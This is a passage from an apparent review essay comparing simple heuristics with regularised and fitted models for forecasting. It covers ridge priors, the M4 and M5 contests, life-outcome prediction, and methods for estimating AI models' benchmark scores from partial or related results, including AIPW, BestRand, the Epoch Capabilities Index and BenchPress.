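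With outcomes coded as +1 or −1, ordinary regression gives a single cue that picked the right item in 8 of 10 training pairs a weight of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Ridge regression adds a penalty θ to the denominator, so θ = 10 reduces the weight to 6/20 = 0.3. If the cue had been right in 800 of 1,000 pairs, the same penalty would give 600/1,010, or 0.594. The penalty's effect therefore becomes negligible as the sample grows. Ridge regression gives the same weight as a Bayesian estimate with a normal prior centred on zero, and a larger θ corresponds to a narrower prior.

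Parpart and her co-authors proved that both heuristics are extreme cases of models like this. For tallying, they assume that the forecaster knows in advance whether each cue counts for or against an item. A higher league position, for instance, never makes a football team less likely to win. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero but become more equal. A choice between two items depends only on the relative size of the weights, so in the limit the model counts every cue the same, as tallying does, and the training data has no influence.

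Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses only what the model learns about the overlap between cues. When this prior is at full strength, each cue gets the weight it would have in a regression using that cue alone. This weight is 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so the football-team cue from the German cities (v = 0.87) would get 0.74. If the choice then follows the cue with the largest weight among those on which the options differ, the result is take-the-best. When the prior is at zero strength, the model is ordinary regression.

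A range of models between these extremes use all the data but give it less weight than ordinary regression does. Parpart and colleagues tested models across this range on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs of items, tested it on the remaining pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying beat it on 11, so the less-is-more effect is real. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training pairs but lost to it with 100. A model with a prior of intermediate strength usually did better than take-the-best, and such a model did better than tallying on all 20 data sets. The best prior strength was roughly the same for small and large samples.

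When the researchers gave the models the direction of every cue in advance, regression beat tallying even with 10 pairs. Much of tallying's advantage must therefore have come from regression assigning some weights the wrong sign, which a little knowledge of the subject could have prevented.

These results show that some model in the range beats the heuristic, but not that a forecaster would find it. Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior strength by looking at accuracy on the test pairs, which a forecaster can't do. The same items also appeared in training and test pairs. When the researchers kept some items out of training, accuracy fell most for the models with weak priors. This slightly improved the heuristics' relative performance, but models with priors of intermediate strength still did best.

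In a follow-up, *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022) pulled the weights towards those of a heuristic instead of zero, which is an odd default when the forecaster already expects the cues to matter. They used 50 training pairs from each of the same 20 data sets and compared the models' best and worst results across all values of the penalty strength, θ. When the penalty was too strong, standard ridge regression did no better than guessing, while the new models fell back on tallying or take-the-best and still gave respectable results. Using scrambled regression weights as the default did not give the same protection, so the heuristics were contributing something useful. The researchers accept that extreme penalties are rare in practice, so the method mainly protects against a badly chosen θ.

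The same approach would suit the regression on 50 benchmark questions. Giving every question a weight of 1/50 reproduces the sample average, so a penalty could pull the fitted weights towards 1/50 rather than zero. The forecast would then stay close to the sample average when there are few source models and move towards the full regression as their number grows.

### Doubt about the evidence itself

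In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tries to reconcile the two camps by deriving take-the-best from a reasoner who doesn't know how reliable the evidence is. The paper uses active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses whatever minimises expected free energy. Each further cue teaches the agent something about the world but also commits it more firmly to a view of its own reliability, which the theory treats as a penalty. Bogdan proves that the agent stops after a finite number of cues if it gives enough probability to extreme values of its own reliability. Under a further condition, called Descending Dominance, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

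This doesn't contradict Good, whose reasoner faces no such penalty. Anyone who cares only about accurate forecasts can reject the penalty, and therefore the conclusion that depends on it.

Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory by having seven language models reason at five different lengths before answering. On questions with deep uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8 to 26). It did not lower accuracy on questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two smallest models. This is evidence that more computation can hurt, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the models received more time to reason, not more data, and accuracy on an ethical dilemma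 depends on how the researcher chooses to score it.

### What changed between M4 and M5

The 20 data sets are small, and theory predicts that complex models improve relative to simple ones as data accumulates. The best-known public tests are the M competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the 1980s.

Entrants in M4, held in 2018, forecast 100,000 series from business, economics, demography and other fields. The main benchmark was the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, a method that forecasts from past values and gives recent ones the most weight. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone all did worse than this benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted version of the naïve method. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than the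 benchmark. The runners-up used machine learning to weight several mostly standard forecasts.

In M5, two years later, teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. This time machine learning won outright. Most of the leading teams used LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the winner was about 22 per cent more accurate than the best benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing.

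The main change was in the data. The M4 series were mostly unrelated, whereas the Walmart products shared stores, seasons and holidays, and came with prices. A pattern learned from one product could improve the forecast for another, so a single model could train on thousands of related series. This reduces variance without adding much bias. Smyl's network had already learned from many series together in M4, which may be why it succeeded where the other neural networks failed.

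The winning method in M5 beat the simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, by 22 per cent, but only about 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark at all. Many entrants were surely amateurs, but nobody could identify the best method until the results were in, and a forecaster who picked a typical machine-learning entry in advance would have done worse than the benchmark.

### Hundreds of life outcomes

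Researchers who predict how people's lives turn out have found much smaller gains from complexity. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, using thousands of survey variables collected from each child's birth to age 9. No entry was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

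Six outcomes are too few to show a general pattern. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict...*, therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, from school suspensions to household income. They had more than 15,000 features for 2,121 families, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, including penalised regressions, decision trees and neural networks. They trained the models on one part of the data, chose the best on a second and measured its accuracy on a third, because the best of many models tends to look more accurate than it is on the data used to choose it. On the outcomes the two studies share, the chosen models did about as well as the winners of the Challenge.

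The measure of accuracy, R², is a skill score that compares a model's squared error with the error from always predicting the average outcome in the training data. The median R² was 0.03, so the chosen model typically removed only 3 per cent of that error. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, it did no better than predicting that average.

Cantrell and colleagues then compared each chosen model with a regression on one feature, the feature with the strongest linear link to the outcome. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. For 31 per cent of all outcomes, the one-feature regression was more accurate on new families than the more complex model chosen in the selection step, even though the regression had been a candidate each time.

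Teenagers' height at 15 appears to be an exception only because the reference predictor was weak. The complex procedure, with its thousands of models, reaches an R² of 0.62, while a regression on the child's sex alone reaches 0.33. Measured against that regression, the procedure's skill score is 1 − 0.38/0.67, or 0.43. When the researchers added a second feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62 and the skill score dropped to zero.

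These results fit the conditions that Einhorn and Hogarth set out for simple rules, because the outcomes are hard to predict and there are about seven features for every family. They don't show that the outcomes are unpredictable in principle because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, low scores support that conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as a small sample or missing features. Cantrell and colleagues note that they did not test newer methods, such as models pre-trained on many different tables of data, and that complex models may gain more from government registers, which cover far more people.

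A larger sample doesn't always make up for failing to ask the right question, though. In a study of births and adoptions that Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey gave better predictions than a large register, largely because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children.

### When nobody knows the right prior

Gigerenzer replies that the Bayesian argument assumes knowledge that a forecaster under uncertainty lacks. Savage built his theory for "small worlds", in which a person can list every possible state of the world and every consequence of each act. Gigerenzer argues that outside small worlds, following the theory's rules is not guaranteed to lead to better decisions. Parpart and colleagues themselves claim the best balance between prior and data only for a correctly specified Bayesian model.

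The earlier example of a new AI model illustrates this condition. With 50 questions, the sample average had a variance of 37.5, and the previous model's score had a squared bias of 25. The best mixture of the two gives the sample average a weight of 25/(25 + 37.5), or 0.4, and has an expected squared error of 15. With 200 questions, the best weight rises to about 0.73 and the error falls to 6.8, compared with 9.4 for the sample average alone. At every sample size, some mixture beats both forecasts, as the Bayesian argument implies.

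But to work out that weight, the forecaster has to know that the new model is 5 points better than the old one. If they assume 5 points and the true improvement is 20, the mixture with a weight of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.16 × 37.5 + 0.36 × 400, or 150. That is four times the error they would have expected if they had ignored the prior information and used the sample average alone.

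The reply isn't an argument for heuristics in general, because relying on the previous score alone would have been even worse, with an error of 400. On Parpart and colleagues' analysis, someone who uses tallying has also chosen an extremely strong prior. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a heuristic is much like choosing a prior, and that with little data it may be impossible to test which heuristic works best. Gigerenzer has tried to solve that problem by studying which rules suit which environments, and a Bayesian could use his findings to pick a prior.

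Past cases can often supply the missing information. If the developer's last ten models improved by 3 to 7 points each, 5 is a sensible guess for the next one, and cross-validation can set a penalty in much the same way. So the dispute is largely about how much relevant data there is and whether the relation in it will hold. The mixture should win with ten past upgrades and steady progress, but the estimated weight could be far off with only two upgrades, or after a change in how the developer trains its models. More records from before such a change would not fix the estimate. Neither the contests on the 20 data sets nor the life-outcomes study tests what happens after a change like this, and Cantrell and colleagues warn that real predictions about later years may therefore be less accurate than theirs.

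The remaining disagreement is about which comparisons are fair. Take-the-best looks impressive next to a regression with no penalty, but less so next to one with a well-chosen prior. Similarly, thousands of models look impressive if the baseline predicts from a child's sex alone, but not if it also uses earlier height. A fair test would compare the heuristic with a regularised model whose penalty was set without access to the test results, and the elaborate model with the best simple rule that someone who knew the subject could have named beforehand.

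## Predicting how a stronger model will score on a known benchmark

Benchmark prediction means estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. It allows the most direct comparison of simple and elaborate prediction rules, because researchers can then run the remaining questions and see which estimate was closest. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on the subject, most of them published since 2024. They explain that benchmark prediction can work because many questions in a benchmark measure overlapping abilities, so a model's results on some of them are good predictors of its results on the rest.

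The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the results of the source models on every question. This gives a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question.
2. Choose a small set of questions, often 50.
3. Run the target model on those questions only.
4. Estimate its full score from its answers, with or without help from the table.

The random sample average, which gave 72 per cent in the opening example, doesn't need the table. Competing methods use the table to pick better questions, to get more information from the answers, or both.

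### What the rivals do with the older models' results

Regression on a random sample uses randomly chosen questions, as the plain average does, but weights the answers by ridge regression on the source models' results.

The anchor-question method groups questions that the source models answered in much the same way, then tests the new model only on the most central question in each group, called the anchor. Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its group, so the anchor for a group of 400 out of 5,000 questions makes up 8 per cent of the estimated score.

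Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different questions. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty β and a number α for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β − αθ))

For a question with α = 1 and β = 1, a model with ability 1 has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 3 has an 88 per cent chance. The forecaster estimates α and β for every question from the source models' results, then finds the ability that best explains the new model's 50 answers. From that ability, the forecaster calculates the new model's chance of success on each of the other questions. A popular version, GP-IRT, combines the resulting estimate with a weighted average over anchor questions.

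Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, is a technique from survey and medical statistics. Zhang and colleagues brought it into benchmark prediction. It starts from the random sample average and corrects it for an unlucky draw. The correction needs a regression that runs the other way round from the one above: its cases are questions rather than models. For each of the 50 sampled questions, the inputs are the source models' results and the outcome is whether the new model got it right. The fitted formula then predicts the new model's result on every question in the benchmark. With n sampled questions out of N, the estimate is

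sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose the new model gets 72 per cent of its 50 questions right. The formula also predicts an average of 72 per cent on those questions, but only 67 per cent on the other 4,950. The sample was probably easier than the rest, so the estimate drops to 72 + 0.99 × (67 − 72), or about 67 per cent.

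A bad formula does little harm here. If its predictions are all 20 points too high, the error cancels out in the subtraction. If they are unrelated to how hard the questions are for the new model, the two averages will usually be close together and the estimate will stay near the sample average. The estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true score as the sample grows, however poor the formula is. The random sample average is also consistent, but regression on a random sample isn't.

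### Similar targets and stronger targets

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods, including these five, on 19 benchmarks with between 277 and 50,000 questions. They had results for fewer than 90 models on some benchmarks and for 448 on others. In the main tests, each target model answered at most 50 questions, and they repeated each test 100 times.

The source models were first drawn at random, so that they resembled the targets. Regression on a random sample of questions reduced the error by a mean of 37 per cent compared with the plain average. Searching 10,000 random samples for the best one raised this reduction only to 42 per cent. Methods that chose questions by clustering did no better than regression on random questions, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning how the answers relate to the full score. Regression was also much faster to fit, taking 0.02 seconds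 on ImageNet compared with 29 minutes for GP-IRT.

In a harder version of the task, the weakest half of the models were the sources and the strongest 30 per cent were the targets. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points across the 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
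| Random sample average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression's skill score, with the sample average as the reference predictor, falls from 0.40 for similar targets to about −2 for stronger ones. The version that searches 10,000 sets of questions did worse than the sample average on every benchmark. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the sample average on stronger targets. AIPW beat it on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced error by 12.6 per cent on average. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 conference version, Zhang and colleagues write slightly more mildly that few methods beat the sample average, but the findings are the same.

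Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a plain average would need about 137 questions to match the regression's 2.9-point error on similar models, but only about 66 to match AIPW's 4.0-point error on stronger models. On similar models, regression on 50 questions has a lower error (2.9 points) than a plain average of 100 (3.3 points). This contradicts the claim by Zhang and colleagues that, even for similar models, no method beats a plain average with twice as many questions.

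They also measured how closely each target resembled its sources. Two models that are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time would match on 56 per cent of questions by chance (both right on 48 per cent, both wrong on 8). If they actually match on 78 per cent, which is halfway between 56 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly all the methods that use the table, the error tended to be larger for targets with low similarity to the sources. AIPW showed the same pattern, because its correction helps only if the older models' results predict which questions the new model gets right. A correlation of 0.5 between predictions and results would reduce the typical error by about 13 per cent at most. The sample average showed no such pattern, as expected, because it does not use the sources.

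### How a sensible adjustment turns into a large error

An invented example shows how a fitted rule can be good for one model and bad for another. Suppose the source models average 60 per cent on a benchmark. One forecaster predicts that the new model will score its average on 50 random questions. Another moves that average 40 per cent of the way towards 60, so a sample result of 70 becomes 66. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points around 60, this adjustment is close to the best possible compromise between the sample result and the source models' average.

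The table gives the typical error of each forecast in points, measured as the root mean squared error.

| New model's true score | 50-question average | Estimate pulled towards 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 73 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 12.3 |

For a model that resembles its predecessors, the pull removes more than a third of the error. At a true score of 73, the two forecasts are equally good. At 90, the pull lowers the forecast by an average of 12 points, which accounts for nearly all of the pulled forecast's error. With 200 questions, the plain average's error halves to 2.1 points, but the pulled forecast still misses by about 12.1. The regression in the experiment behaved similarly, and its error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points when the sample grew from 50 to 200 questions.

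Real regressions learn to do something like moving the forecast towards the old average, although they contain no explicit rule for it. A right answer to one question is only weak evidence that a model has a high overall score, so a formula that minimises error on the source models raises its forecast only a little for good results. The ridge penalty strengthens this effect, and at full strength it makes every forecast equal to the average score of the source models. Pulling the weights towards 1/50 instead of zero would be much safer when the new model is better than all the old ones, but none of the 11 methods does this.

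Item response theory stays more accurate for stronger models, probably because it estimates the new model's ability from that model's own answers and uses a curve that extends beyond the source models' abilities. GP-IRT also includes a weighted average of the new model's actual scores on the questions it answered, which limits how much errors in the fitted part can affect the prediction.

### A better fitted method meets the same problem

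Ordinary ridge regression might be too crude a baseline. Sam Bowyer, Acyr Locatelli and Kris Cao developed a stronger one, mRMR++, in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. It picks questions one at a time, choosing those whose results are most informative about the full score and overlap least with the questions already picked. Its regression can also give weight to pairs of questions, since getting two particular questions right may be more informative than the two results added together.

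The tests used seven benchmarks, 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. That is about 54 questions on the smallest benchmark and 1,200 on the largest, so the errors aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. When the source models were weaker than the targets, the targets were always the top 30 per cent. The table shows mean absolute errors in points, averaged so that benchmarks with widely spread scores count for less.

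| Method | Sources cover the whole range | Sources from the weakest 70% | Sources from the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 1.93 | 7.36 | 10.46 |
| GP-IRT | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Anchor questions | 3.77 | 7.52 | 9.04 |
| Random sample average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

The new method's error is about half that of the random average when the sources cover the whole range of scores, but more than three times as large when they come from the weakest half. Even in the middle column, where the targets begin just above the best possible source, it misses by 7.6 points. Random sampling beats every method there except AIPW. AIPW's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because its 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps that of the plain average. Its 18 wins out of 19 in the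 earlier study are better evidence for it.

A fitted formula can get the order of strong models wrong as well as their scores, perhaps because it relies on questions that nearly all of them get right. With sources from the weakest half, mRMR++ puts about 24 per cent of pairs of target models in the wrong order, compared with 12 per cent for the random average. With sources from the whole range, mRMR++ gets 8 per cent of pairs wrong and the random average just under 12 per cent.

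Bowyer and colleagues note that their method tends to predict scores that are too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and they advise against using it on models much better or worse than the source models. They designed it for tasks such as following a model through training, when a developer has to run the same tests on many similar versions. For that purpose, it is clearly better than a random average.

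In another test, they left out every model from one family, such as Google's or Meta's, and then predicted that family's scores. The error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.50 points, compared with 2.68 for the random average. An unfamiliar developer made little difference as long as the source models still covered the range of scores.

Methods that use even richer information can also beat random sampling when the models are similar. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) pick questions using the source models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer. With only ten source models and 50 questions, their method's predictions were off by 3.2 to 4.5 points on three benchmarks, compared with 3.7 to 5.4 for random sampling. This is a real improvement when few older results are available, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues split the models at random,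 so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would predict a much stronger model's score.

### Usually good, occasionally bad

The average score on a random sample of 50 questions predicts stronger models' scores best, even though such a sample can easily mislead. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that most random samples give small errors, but a few give much larger ones. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, probably because they have similar designs and overlapping training data, so a sample with too many easy questions overestimates almost every model's score.

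If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their results, the typical size of this shared error is

s = c · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), with c = √((N − n)/(n(N − 1)))

Here M is the number of models and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, about 0.46 for models that are right 70 per cent of the time. With 50 questions out of 5,000, 100 models and an invented correlation of 0.3, the shared error is about 3.6 points. With no correlation it would be 0.6, because the models' separate errors would largely cancel out. Adding more models barely reduces the shared error, since even a million would leave 3.5 points.

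A shared error has little effect on a ranking of models that all answered the same questions. It matters more when someone compares a new model's score on a sample with an old model's score on the full benchmark. In the opening example, the new model scored 72 per cent on 50 questions and its predecessor scored 70 per cent on all 5,000. Before treating the 2 points as progress, the forecaster should look up how the old model did on the same 50 questions. If it got 76 per cent of them right, the sample was easier than the full benchmark and the new model may well be worse.

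The paper's own method, BestRand, automates a check of this kind. To choose 50 questions, it draws a pool of 200 at random and runs five older models on it. It then draws 128 sets of 50 from the pool and keeps the set on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The new model answers that set, and the estimate is its average score, with no fitted weights.

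The researchers compared BestRand with six other methods on 70 benchmarks, using between 2 and 50 per cent of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for random sampling and 2.92 for BestRand. On ten agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, the errors rose to 6.14 and 5.43 points. With samples of 2 per cent, the errors on these benchmarks were 13.3 and 11.9 points, so neither method is much use with so few tasks.

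The methods were also tested on two shifts that matter for predicting how new models will score. In one, the methods learned from the results of low-scoring models and predicted those of high-scoring ones. In the other, they learned from older models and predicted newer ones, which is closer to what a forecaster does in practice.

| Method | From weaker to stronger models | From older to newer models |
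|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Random sample average | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench (clusters of questions) | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| TinyBenchmarks (item response theory) | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| Anchor questions | 5.63 | 8.23 |
| SparseEval (linear regression) | 21.50 | 24.32 |

Random sampling again does better than every method that learns from past results, but the next two methods are only 0.1 to 0.4 points worse, a gap much smaller than the variation between benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include AIPW, so it is unclear which of the two improved averages is better.

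Unlike mRMR++, the fitted methods in this study also did worse than random sampling on new model families. This is probably because the main experiments gave them only five older models to learn from, while Bowyer and colleagues used 30, spread across the whole range of scores. SparseEval's linear regression was off by about 21 points on the text benchmarks even without any shift. As the number of older models grew into the hundreds, the fitted methods improved, and the best of them roughly matched BestRand.

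### A different reason for the simple rule to win

Gigerenzer's argument about variance accounts for the failure with five source models, where there is too little data to fit the weights reliably, but not for the failure on stronger models. In his contests, heuristics such as tallying win because their low variance makes up for their bias. The random sample average instead has no systematic error but high variance, since a different sample of 50 questions could move it by 6 points. The fitted rule has lower variance, but it is consistently wrong on the new model because it depends on a relation between answers and full scores that no longer holds.

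A forecaster can reduce variance by adding source models or using a better penalty, but if the relation itself has changed, adding more weak models would only increase confidence in the wrong weights. The result therefore fits Gigerenzer's argument about uncertainty better than his argument about small samples. However, the sample average does use information about the new situation, because it measures the new model directly on questions from the benchmark being predicted.

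Older models' results can still improve a forecast. AIPW and BestRand both use them to judge whether the sample of questions is too easy or too hard, then estimate the new model's score from its own answers, and both methods beat the plain average. This supports the reply that extra information hurts only when a method uses it badly. The improvement is modest, though. With 50 questions, AIPW gains about half a point on stronger models, and with 200 its advantage almost disappears, partly because 200 questions are already most of a small benchmark. Anyone who can't easily get the older models' results on each question loses little by taking a somewhat larger random sample instead.

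The fitted methods also tend to underestimate the strongest models' scores, so a developer who used one to check for a dangerous ability could conclude that a new model is below a limit it has already passed. The sample average is as likely to be too high as too low, and its typical error is easy to calculate from the sample.

Its main drawback is that somebody has to run the new model. Fifty quiz questions take little time, but fifty long programming tasks may be expensive, and an outside forecaster may have no access to the model. BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, avoids running the benchmark by predicting the missing score from the model's results on other benchmarks.

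## Predicting a score on a benchmark the model has not taken

A model's score on a benchmark it has not taken can be predicted only if models that do well on some benchmarks also tend to do well on others. If they do, one or two numbers per model may be enough to reproduce most of its scores on many benchmarks. Here is a table of invented scores for four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | Overall level | Lean |
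|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 15 | −20 | +5 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 35 | −10 | −5 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 55 | +10 | −5 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 55 | +20 | +5 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | | |

A model's overall level is its average distance from the benchmark averages. Model A is 20 points below average in science, 15 in maths and 25 in coding, so its level is −20. Adding that level to the benchmark averages predicts scores of 40, 30 and 20. The science prediction is exact, and the other two are off by 5 points. A model's lean is the number of points it gains in maths and loses in coding relative to its overall level. Using both the level and the lean reproduces all twelve scores exactly.

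Principal component analysis, which Pimpale and colleagues used for one of their capability scores, finds such numbers automatically. The second component captures as much as possible of the variation the first leaves. In this table, the first component weights the three benchmarks equally and accounts for 94 per cent of the variation. The second is maths minus coding and accounts for the other 6 per cent.

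Suppose a new model scores 65 in science, which is 5 points above average. From that score alone, the forecast is 5 points above average everywhere, or 55 in maths and 45 in coding. If the model then scores 60 in maths, its lean must be +5, and the forecast for coding drops to 40. A rule with only one number per model would have raised the coding forecast after the good maths result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

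Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a one-number summary called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the S-shaped curve from item response theory, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model with index C has an expected score of

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty, the index at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates the index of every model and the curve of every benchmark together, using models that have taken several of the same benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index.

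A forecaster predicts a missing score by looking up the model's index on the benchmark's curve. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, an index of 150 gives a score of 50 per cent, 160 gives 73, 170 gives 88 and 180 gives 95. A 10-point gain in the index raises the score by 23 points in the middle of the curve but only 7 near the top. Scores on a benchmark that nearly every model passes are therefore easy to predict, though they provide little information about ability.

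Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's index can change when new ones are added, even if its own scores haven't changed. A backtest therefore has to recompute the index for each date. The index can also be too high for a model whose developer trained it to do well on popular benchmarks, and too low for a specialised model. Epoch publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have an index of 160 in maths and 155 overall.

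How well a single number can predict a model's score on a new benchmark depends on how closely benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test makes surprisingly little difference.

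These figures probably overstate how well one benchmark predicts another among current models. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. If four new models all beat four old ones on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks rank the models within each generation in opposite orders, the rank correlation across all eight is still 0.52. Someone who used one benchmark to predict which of two new models would score higher on the other would do worse than guessing.

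Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured part of this effect with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size explained, the correlation fell to 0.48, so a good deal of the agreement came from large models beating small ones, but substantial agreement remained.

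### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. One large component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, as they would be for a general ability. The second component is only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce.

That second component has positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on vision tests and very hard maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agents.

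Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the large first component. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the existence of Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation.

If one underlying ability drives both scores, a strong maths score will remain a good sign for coding whatever developers do. But if the scores are correlated because of developers' priorities, the correlation can disappear as soon as a company decides to specialise, and past scores won't reveal the change in advance. Gigerenzer has this kind of change in mind when he argues that more data doesn't help under uncertainty.

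### BenchPress

Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research tested how well such summaries predict missing scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores from company announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3 per cent) contain a score. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores in four steps.

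1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90 to 95 counts as much as going from 50 to 68.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and all benchmarks have the same spread.
3. Fit the known cells with the formula m + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Here m is the model's average on the rescaled benchmarks, u₁ and u₂ are two further numbers for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two weights for the benchmark. A ridge penalty keeps the u's and v's small.
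4. Undo the first two steps to get a forecast in ordinary points.

Like the lean in the invented table, the two products adjust a forecast according to how well a model's strengths match what a benchmark requires.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors by experiment. They used a related method for filling in tables and found that the error on hidden scores was lowest with two factors and rose when they added more. They repeated the test on the 17 newest models, with all the other new models removed from the table. Two factors were still best on the stretched scale, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on ordinary scores.

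They also report that two components explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in parts of the table that have no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so a few components are bound to explain most of the variation.

For the main comparison, they hid half of each model's known scores and forecast the hidden scores with 12 methods and seven ways of rescaling the data. The table shows the median percentage error for five of the methods, all using the stretched scale. For example, a miss of 4 points on a true score of 50 is an error of 8 per cent.

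| Forecast | Median error (%) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | 15.6 |
| The model's average standing on other benchmarks | 11.8 |
| A small neural network | 9.7 |
| The average score of the most similar models | 9.4 |
| BenchPress | 7.8 |

The first two rules have no parameters to tune. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for the benchmark's average and 8.2 for the model's average standing, calculated without the stretching step. The neural network is more flexible than BenchPress but less accurate, as we might expect with so few scores. An average of regressions that each used one related benchmark came very close to BenchPress, with an error of 8.0 per cent, but it could forecast only 79 per cent of the hidden scores.

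BenchPress's skill score also depends on the reference. It is 0.50 against the benchmark's average but only 0.34 against the model's average standing, which takes seconds to calculate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried BenchPress on two tables built from other public collections. Its median error was 2.9 points on both, compared with 4.1 and 7.0 points for predicting the benchmark's median. Those results are good, but the benchmark's median is a weak reference because anyone who knows a model's other scores can do better than assume the model is typical.

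Some of the 4.6-point error is unavoidable. The published scores come from different test set-ups, which can change a result by more than 5 points, and rerunning the same test can change it by 1 to 3 points. Several of the maths benchmarks have only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than 3 points.

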